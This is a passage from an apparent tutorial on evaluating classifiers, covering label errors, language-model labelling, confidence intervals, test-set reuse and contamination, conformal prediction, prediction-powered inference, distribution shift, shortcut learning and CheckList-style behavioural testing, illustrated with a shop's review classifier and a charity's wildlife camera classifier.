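| ImageNet | about 12% | Trained annotators relabelled every image | Volkov and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 15.7% | Raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed | Guo, using a 2020 relabelling |
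| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.8% | About 50 people voted on each image | Guo |
| IMDB reviews | 2.9% | Five workers judged each flagged label | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon reviews | 3.9% | Five workers judged each of 1,000 flagged labels | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Posts about a topic | 23.3% | Researchers rechecked 120 posts | *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors* |

The figures from Northcutt and colleagues are minimums, because the workers saw only labels that the software had flagged. That probably explains much of the difference between 5.8% and 12% for ImageNet. Even the two full relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right, so there is no exact error rate.

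Many of ImageNet's problems come from requiring one label per photograph. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several categories in 33.3% of the images, and none from any category in 3.8%. The original label often reflected the search query used to find the image. The charity will have the same problem whenever a photograph shows both a zebra and a giraffe, so its guide has to specify which one to name or allow both.

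### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a review classifier is right 98% of the time, and 3% of the test labels are wrong at random. The classifier matches the test label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.9512

It therefore scores about 95.1%, and even a perfect classifier would score only 97%. If the shop knows the labels' error rate, it can reverse the calculation and recover the 98%.

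Real labelling mistakes are rarely random, though. The classifier scores 99% if its errors all fall on wrongly labelled reviews, because it then gives the same wrong answers as the labels, and 95% if none of them do. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. This bound holds when labelling mistakes are random, but fails when the classifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

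Results on ImageNet suggest that classifiers learn labelling mistakes from their training data. Volkov and colleagues compared EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, with the general model GPT-5.4. On single-category images whose original label was right, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. On those whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the corrected answer only 35.6% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GPT-5.4. Across all images that contained a valid category, the new labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by only 0.05. Part of the gain comes from accepting any of several correct labels, but the old labels had still made the gap between the two models look larger than it was.

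Wrong labels can also lead a buyer to choose the worse classifier. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the models they compared. But the smaller network ResNet-18 would have scored higher than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if mislabelled images had made up six percentage points more of the test set.

### Labels written by language models

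The shop may want to use a language model instead of annotators, because it can label thousands of reviews cheaply. Nakamura and colleagues labelled texts for 14 political science tasks and gave 13 models the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models' labels also differed from a researcher's more often on texts that the other two researchers labelled differently. A group of 165 online workers matched the researchers less well than the models did.

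This is good evidence that recent models can label about as consistently as careful people working from the same page of instructions. But the researchers had no training or practice round, and a trained team would probably have agreed more. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reached a less favourable result on evaluative language, which is closer to the shop's task. Neither the human nor the model labels were consistent enough to train a classifier on, though none of the human annotators was a native English speaker. The study recommends checking models on each new task.

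Good average agreement with human labels can also hide mistakes that all go in the same direction. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Using 100 human labels was better at avoiding false positives than using 100,000 model labels. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but adding more of their labels won't remove a consistent bias, such as labelling polite complaints as positive.

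The shop can check a model on a small sample. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes the Alternative Annotator Test, which needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It checks whether the model agrees with the group at least as well as a member of the group does. The shop can also correct for the model's known mistakes, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops. Suppose a check against people shows that the model approves 95% of the classifier's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model approves 89% of the classifier's answers on new reviews, the classifier's estimated accuracy on them is (0.89 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 92%. This works only if the model's error rates are the same on the new reviews as in the check.

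Another option is to show annotators a model's suggestion and let them change it. In their ImageNet work, Kisel and colleagues had annotators look again at difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and the annotators adopted its answer about half the time. Suggestions are useful there because annotators can look again and see an object they missed, but with opinions there is less to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found that online workers often adopted a model's suggestions on subjective tasks, which changed the mix of labels. Models then scored higher against those labels, and the workers saved no time. If the shop's classifier is a language model, the shop's annotators should therefore record their own answers before they see any suggestion.

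## Estimating accuracy from held-out labels

The shop draws 2,000 reviews at random and has people label them. The classifier gives the same label for 1,880, or 94.0%. The shop wants to know how often the classifier would match people's labels on all the reviews it receives, most of which nobody will label.

### Why a random sample is enough

Let a be the classifier's true accuracy on the shop's reviews, with the human label taken as correct. The classifier then matches the human label on each randomly drawn test review with probability a. If the shop draws the reviews independently, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The measured share of matches equals a on average, and the typical gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test reviews. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) calls this well known for any model trained without using the test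 set.

This argument doesn't use the network's weights or layers, so it works equally well for a network with a billion weights, a word-list rule or a new employee. It also doesn't require a formula for c(x), and it holds whether the shop receives a hundred thousand reviews or ten million.

The accuracy estimate requires that the test reviews are drawn independently from the reviews the shop cares about, and that the developer finalized the classifier before using any test labels. Even then, it measures agreement with the labels, including the incorrect ones.

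### A confidence interval for 1,880 out of 2,000

A different random sample would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. If the shop repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The usual formula approximates the binomial distribution by a normal (bell-shaped) one. With â for the measured accuracy, the interval is:

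â ± 1.96 √(â(1 − â) / n)

For the shop, this is 0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000), or 94.0% plus or minus 1.0 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval but involves no approximation:

Pr(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 3.0 points for 2,000 reviews. The margin is larger because the inequality holds for any sample size and any accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most. It does not account for the smaller variation in scores near 94%.

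The normal formula, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), is unreliable when the test is small or the classifier makes very few errors. If the classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the shop could be certain of 100% accuracy. With one to three errors, the interval extends past 100% in a test of any realistic size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

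In these cases the shop should use an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. It contains every accuracy for which the observed result would not be surprisingly high or low. If all n answers are right, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.025^(1/n).

| Result | Normal approximation | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,880 of 2,000 | 93.0% to 95.0% | 92.9% to 95.0% | 91.0% to 97.0% |
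| 36 of 40 | 80.7% to 99.3% | 76.3% to 97.2% | 68.5% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 69.6% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays accurate on small samples. Their preference is reasonable for routine reports, but the exact interval seems better for a safety claim because it contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

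### How many labels a very low error rate needs

Now suppose a classifier makes no errors on n test items. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, we find the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This result, known as the rule of three, follows because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 3,000 trials, the shop can claim an error rate below about 0.1%.

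Claiming an error rate below one in a million would require testing the classifier on about three million labelled examples without a single error. At ten seconds a label, the labelling would take over 8,300 hours, or more than four years for one full-time employee. If the classifier made one error, the test would need about 4.7 million labels. The labels would also have to be almost perfect. If 0.7% of them were clearly wrong, as in the IMDB test set, about 21,000 of the three million would count as errors even for a perfect classifier.

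Engineers who build aircraft controls have long faced the same problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system would fail about once every ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

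Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a classifier after each error has the same problem and can also introduce new errors.

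A proof could in principle support a claim that the error rate is one in a billion, but it would need a formal specification, which the shop doesn't have. Testing alone can support much weaker claims, which are often enough for a shop.

### Related items and small subgroups

The charity's cameras take ten photographs each time an animal passes, so a test set of 2,000 photographs might come from only 200 animal visits. If the classifier gets all ten photographs from a visit right or all ten wrong, the 2,000 photographs give only as much information about its accuracy as 200 independent ones. At 94% accuracy, the margin of error is then 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.0.

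Bowyer and colleagues describe a standard correction, which adds a term to the squared standard error, the quantity under the square root in the normal formula:

(1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − â)(yⱼ − â)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the classifier got item i right and 0 if not, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same group. Even with the correction, the intervals are unreliable when the test is small. The charity can avoid the problem by testing on one photograph per visit.

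Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on small subgroups. If only 40 of the shop's 2,000 reviews are about smoke alarms and the classifier gets 36 right, its accuracy on such reviews could plausibly be from 76% to 97%. To estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point for each of 20 product types, the shop would need roughly 2,000 labels per type, or 40,000 in all. It can label extra smoke-alarm reviews, but must then weight each product type by its real share of reviews when calculating overall accuracy.

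When the shop checks many subgroups, at least one interval is likely to miss the true accuracy. With 20 separate 95% intervals, the chance of this is about 64%. If accuracy looks unusually low for one product type, the sample may just have been unlucky, so the shop should label more reviews of that type before acting.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same reviews

Suppose a second classifier gets 1,860 of the same 2,000 reviews right, or 93.0%. If the two scores came from separate samples, the difference would be 1.0 point plus or minus 1.5, and the shop couldn't tell which classifier was better. But both classifiers labelled the same reviews, and they probably mislabelled many of the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing their results question by question.

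For each review, let d be 1 if only the first classifier is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first alone is right on 50 reviews and the second alone on 30. The average of d is 20/2,000, or 1.0 point, and the normal formula applied to d gives a margin of 0.9 points, so the first classifier is probably better. If the numbers were 120 and 100 instead, the average would be the same but the margin would be 1.5 points, so either classifier could be better.

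Published rankings often omit this uncertainty. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Using one test set many times

Developers usually test more than one version. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of the review classifier, each with a true accuracy of 94% and independent errors. The best will score about 95.3% on the 2,000 reviews through luck alone.

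If all the versions existed before the test, a small change to Hoeffding's inequality accounts for this. The shop divides the permitted 5% chance of a misleading result among the k versions, which gives:

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

The margin grows slowly, from 3.0 points for one version to 4.6 for 100 and 5.7 for 10,000.

This bound no longer applies if the developer uses each score to decide what to try next. In the extreme case, the developer could submit a list of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After about 2,000 attempts, the developer would know every label and could score 100% with a program that is useless on new reviews. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

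Studies of real test sets have found that reuse does much less harm than this example might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams repeatedly check their progress on one test set and a second, unused set decides the winner. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, where high scores on the reused set don't carry over to new data. When other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell but the ranking of the models changed little. Later work attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images.

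In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test set to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 models and chose the best of 30 random training settings using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small text tasks. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two pairs of models swapped ranks, and the models in both pairs were too close to separate. But when only one model in a comparison was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival.

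These results are reassuring about careless reuse of a test set, but not about a developer who is trying to get the highest score. Fregonara and colleagues point out that trying random settings is a weak way to exploit a test set, and that methods which learn from each score could inflate the result more. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), theory also suggests that reuse does less harm when there are many possible labels, so the charity is at less risk than the shop. Both can avoid most of the problem by making choices on validation data and using the test set once.

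### Test items in the training data

Test items can also end up in a network's training data. The network may then answer correctly from memory, so its score is a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs. This is especially likely with general language models because they are trained on text from the public web, which includes many test sets and the shop's own reviews.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four public base models, which are language models that can continue a text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Given a few examples from a test set, some wrote out other test questions and their answers word for word. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered its average over 20 test sets from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. Two of the other models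 lost less than two points.

The 16.6-point drop probably overstates the effect of the leak, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. But a model may also have memorised items that it didn't reproduce in this test.

Controlled experiments measure the effect of contamination more clearly. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added test questions to the training data of small language models. Four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million weights and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion, when both were trained on the same amount of text. With enough further training on new text, the effect of even 144 copies could disappear.

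When test data leaks into training near the end, its effect on scores has less time to fade. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers included three copies of six test sets in a model's final training data. That model's average score was 10.8 points higher than that of a model trained on a similar amount of clean data.

Rewording the test items can expose memorisation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text that included copies of a mathematics test. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but the gain vanished when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. The shop could reword some of its test reviews without changing their meaning and see whether accuracy falls. A small fall might only mean that the new wording is harder to classify.

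Test images that leak into the training data can raise or lower a classifier's score, depending on whether their training and test labels match. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) looked for ImageNet's validation images in LAION, a collection of 400 million web images. A classifier trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the 2,281 validation images with near-identical copies there and 53.5% on those without. Because the images with copies were a small share of the test, removing them lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points. Some validation images also have near-identical copies in ImageNet's own training set. A network trained on that set scored 96% on these images when the training and validation labels matched and 31% when they differed.

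A test may be unsound even if removing near-duplicate images barely changes the score. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8% of the test images in a popular collection of brain scans had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing them hardly changed the scores of nine kinds of network. But among the test images that could be traced to a patient, 95.5% came from someone whose other scans were in the training set. A program given only file details, such as image size, could also distinguish scans with tumours from those without, with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups).

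The charity faces the same risk if photographs from one camera are in both the training and test sets, since a network could learn to associate a particular waterhole with zebras. To estimate how the classifier will perform at new sites, the charity should keep all the photographs from some cameras out of training. The shop has an easier solution because new reviews arrive every day. It can test on reviews written after training ended and keep their labels private.

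### Conformal prediction

A test score doesn't show which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the 1990s, makes the classifier return a set of labels that contains the human label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The simplest version works as follows for the charity:

1. People label n new photographs, called the calibration set, which nobody used in training.
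2. For each one, the charity calculates 1 minus the score (between 0 and 1) that the classifier gave to the human label. A high result means the classifier did badly.
3. It sorts the results and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here α is the permitted rate of misses.
4. For a new photograph, it returns every label for which 1 minus the classifier's score is at most q.

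With 999 calibration photographs and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest result. If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.15. A blurred photograph that scores 0.55 for fox, 0.30 for jackal and 0.10 for dog would get the set "fox or jackal".

The guarantee for a new photograph X with human label Y is:

Pr[Y is in the set for X] ≥ 1 − α

To prove this, we rank the new photograph's result among the 999 others. If all 1,000 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 900, in which case its set contains the human label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the proof requires no assumptions about the model. A bad classifier gets the same guarantee but returns larger sets, which are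 less useful.

Exchangeability is the essential assumption. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but it fails if the charity calibrates on summer photographs and uses the classifier in winter. The sets cover the label the annotators would give, whether or not it is right.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over photographs and over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 999, the real rate will usually be between 88% and 92%. The rate could also differ between groups of photographs, such as 50% for the tenth taken at night and about 94% for the rest. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee the rate for every individual input. The only way to guarantee it in general is to return all the labels every time. The charity can still calibrate separately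 for night-time photographs if it has enough labelled examples.

Prediction sets are less informative when there are only two labels. If the shop wants the sets to contain the correct label 99% of the time, its 94% accurate classifier will return both "positive" and "negative" for some reviews, which staff can read themselves. If the shop wants only 90%, the classifier will return no label for some reviews, because it is already right more often than required.

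### Prediction-powered inference

The shop could narrow its confidence interval by adding labels from a language model, but those labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small number of human labels to correct for that bias.

For each review, let Z be 1 if the classifier matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Let g be the same for the language model's label. The shop knows g for a large sample, and both Z and g for a small one. Its estimate of accuracy is:

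average of g on the large sample + average of (Z − g) on the small sample

Suppose the classifier matches the model's labels on 93.0% of 20,000 reviews. On another 500 reviews, it matches the human labels 94.0% of the time and the model's labels 92.8%. The correction is the difference, 1.2 points, and adding it to 93.0% gives an estimated accuracy of 94.2%.

How much the shop gains depends on how often the model agrees with people. If they disagree on 10 of the 500 reviews (2%), the margin is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 from the 500 human labels alone. The shop would need about 1,300 human labels to do as well without the model. If they disagree on 5% of reviews, the margin is about 2.0 points, so the 20,000 model labels add very little. At 8%, the margin is 2.5 points, which is wider than with the human labels alone.

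*PPI++* (2023) solves this last problem by multiplying g by a number λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ uses the data to choose a suitable value in between. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any λ fixed in advance, the estimate remains unbiased even if the model's labels are biased.

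The method makes no assumptions about how the language model works or how accurate it is, but it assumes that both samples are random draws from the same reviews and that nobody used the 500 human labels to train the model or adjust its prompt. If people had labelled only the reviews that looked difficult, the correction would be wrong for the other 20,000. The usual intervals also rely on the normal approximation, which is rough here because the correction depends on only ten reviews.

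## Testing on inputs unlike the held-out sample

The shop's 94% is an estimate of accuracy on reviews drawn in the same way as its test sample. It doesn't measure accuracy on kinds of review missing from the sample, and it may be wrong once the mix of reviews changes. The shop can't remove this uncertainty by testing every possible input, because there are far too many.

### The number of possible inputs

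There are about 10 to the power 362,500 possible colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. If a classifier reads reviews as tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible texts of 20 tokens. A computer that classified a billion of these texts per second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years to classify them all.

Most of these texts are gibberish, but even without the gibberish there would be too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ texts. The same computer would need about 3,000 years to test them, and nobody could label them all.

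### A change in the mix of reviews

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in use and those in the test sample. Suppose the classifier is right on 97% of plain reviews and 70% of sarcastic ones. If 5% of reviews are sarcastic, its accuracy is:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.9565

The classifier's accuracy is about 95.7%. If the shop starts selling video games and 30% of its reviews are then sarcastic, accuracy falls to 88.9%, even though the classifier is as good as before on each kind of review.

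If the shop marked which test reviews were sarcastic, it needs only the new share of sarcastic reviews to predict such a fall. The prediction will be rough, because a test set of 2,000 would contain about 100 sarcastic reviews, so the 70% could be off by nine points either way. Gamers may also be sarcastic in ways that kettle buyers are not, in which case the 70% no longer applies. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes a study of writing about the nuclear industry in which models specialised in that topic struggled with sarcasm, while general models did better.

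### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Their experiment, reported in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, nevertheless provides some of the best evidence that small shifts matter.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of them labelled the images. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. At least ten online workers saw each candidate in a grid of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a named object. The researchers mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to compare how often workers selected old and new images. The final ImageNet set had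 10,000 images.

Every model lost accuracy. The best one on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best on ImageNet from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of that.

Another suspect was the repeated use of the old test sets. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. On ImageNet, the results instead lay close to this line:

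new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points.

The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. Recht and colleagues drew two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images and removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand. The sets differed in how often workers had selected their images.

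| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change from the old accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Workers selected them most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A choice that most reports would not mention moved accuracy by 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the fall to the matching. With so few workers per image, the measured share was only a rough estimate, and the new images that seemed to match the old ones were on average less clear. Correcting for this left 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points unexplained.

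Wrong labels may account for some of the rest. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the corrected ImageNet labels 4.7% of the time and the new set's labels 11.2% of the time. From the difference, they estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that the two models agree on a wrong answer equally often on both sets, which is doubtful if the new images are harder.

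### Recent models on unfamiliar images

Newer models still lose accuracy on the new images, but less than older models did. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large pretrained networks, each with a simple classifier trained on top. The strongest scored 88% to 89% on the old ImageNet images and 81% to 82% on the new ones. The line from 2019 would have predicted 78% or 79% for them on the new images.

On some sets of difficult photographs, the best networks are nearly as accurate as people. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real photographs that an older type of network got wrong. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people name about 90% of them correctly. The best network in the *DINOv3* comparison scored 89.0%.

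Other shifts still cause problems. Volkov and colleagues found that all ten of their models lost points, from about one to ten, on toys, drawings and other imitations of an object. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version of 24 kinds of visual puzzle and 80.6% on a version meant to be unfamiliar. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of the models was trained on these puzzles for the test, so the second version may simply be harder.

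Tests on artificial shifts can also overestimate how well a classifier will handle real ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on datasets with controlled changes but often less well on real datasets, which included photographs from wildlife cameras. The charity's classifier could have the same problem, because fog, dirt and tilted mounts will affect the cameras all at once.

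The stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found don't hold for every shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied changes such as snow or a cartoon style at increasing strength, and for some of these changes the models' ranking changed as the strength increased. To find the best classifier for heavy snow, the charity has to compare classifiers on images with heavy snow.

### Shortcuts

A classifier can learn a rule that gives the right answers on the held-out sample but not in the conditions where people want to use the classifier. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut and argues that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem.

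*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Held-out photographs from the same clinics have the same marks, so the network scores well on them. The marks would be missing for a patient whom no doctor had examined yet.

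For the charity, the most likely shortcut is the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used existing classifiers to measure how closely each object was related to the one originally there. All 35 models did worse as the mismatch grew, scoring 9 to 19 points lower on the worst matches than on the best. When the researchers removed the object and filled in the gap, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

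However, accuracy rose with the mismatch on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings. The steady decline also disappeared when Bersch and colleagues measured mismatch by the meanings of the words instead.

When a classifier does worse on photographs with unusual backgrounds, the background may not be the only cause. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal against usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions, did significantly worse on the unusual ones. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap remained after the background had been masked out. The two groups must also differ in some other way, perhaps in pose or lighting. If the charity's classifier does badly at a new site, staff should try masking the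 background before they decide on the cause.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The ink marks would mislead any network trained on those photographs, because using the marks raises held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues describe another problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data, which means that held-out accuracy can't be used to tell a good rule from a bad one.

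Suppose every zebra in the charity's photographs stands at a waterhole, and no other animal does. Let s be 1 if the photograph shows stripes and 0 if not, and let g be 1 if it shows a waterhole. A classifier computes

w × s + (1 − w) × g

and answers "zebra" if the result is above 0.5. On these photographs s and g are always equal, so every value of w from 0 to 1 gives perfect accuracy. On a zebra in a forest, the result is w. A classifier with w = 0.8 gets it right and one with w = 0.2 gets it wrong. Training may settle on either, depending on the random numbers it started from.

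D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in real systems. They trained the same network several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random starting point, and confirmed that the copies scored about the same on held-out data. Then they tested the copies for specific weaknesses and compared the results. If all the copies do equally badly, the training data is probably at fault, but if only some do badly, the data didn't determine whether a network would have the weakness. They found such differences between copies in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

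So a good result on unfamiliar inputs applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If the charity retrains its classifier next year with the same code and photographs, it has to repeat the test.

### Tests that compare outputs

All the tests described so far need a label for every new input. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a tester can check a sorting program by shuffling a list and confirming that the output stays the same, without knowing the correct output. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) presents the method as one way to test without an oracle, which is a means of telling whether an output is correct.

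For the review classifier, the relation might be that changing the customer's name should not change the label:

h(x) = h(T(x))

Here T is the operation that changes the name. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. So if a share v of the pairs violates the relation, at least v/2 of all the outputs are wrong.

Passing the test proves much less. As with local robustness, a classifier that gave every review the same label would pass.

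Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a method and software tool called CheckList around such tests. The tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "I didn't love the food", which is negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the label alone, such as replacing one city with another.
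- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make the result more positive.

Templates make it quick to write many sentences. One template that combines five ways to say "didn't", ten verbs like "love" and twenty nouns like "food" gives 1,000 sentences, all expressing negative sentiment.

### What CheckList found

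Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two research networks they had trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| The writer used to hold the opposite opinion | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
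| "Not" before a negative word | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| A negative expectation denied at the end | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

An example of the last kind is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

If changing a place name should not change the correct output, then by the bound above, Google's 20.8% failure rate on place names means that at least 10.4% of its outputs on those messages were wrong.

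A classifier can score well on held-out data and still have a weakness. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the held-out film-review sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. Most of the held-out sentences probably contained other words that indicated the right answer.

These percentages are not error rates on real messages, because few customers write sentences that resemble filled-in templates and the researchers chose to show tests with high failure rates. The systems are also old, and current language models would probably pass most of these tests. The method is still useful for finding faults that someone can then look for in real reviews.

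CheckList also helped people who already knew their system well. The Microsoft team had tested its service extensively, but in a five-hour session with CheckList it thought of about 30 tests and found many faults it hadn't known about. The team said it would make CheckList part of its development process. In a separate study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a network that detects duplicate questions. On average, those without CheckList found 2.2 serious faults, those with its list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2.

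### When the relation is wrong

A metamorphic relation is a small piece of formal specification, and it can be wrong. One of CheckList's invariance tests replaces a neutral word with another that fits the sentence. In one case it changed a traveller's question from "should I be concerned that I'm about to fly" to "should I be concerned when I'm about to fly". The original sounds like a worry about this flight and this airline, whereas the new version could be a general question about flying. A classifier that treated them differently would fail the test, although a person might treat them differently too.

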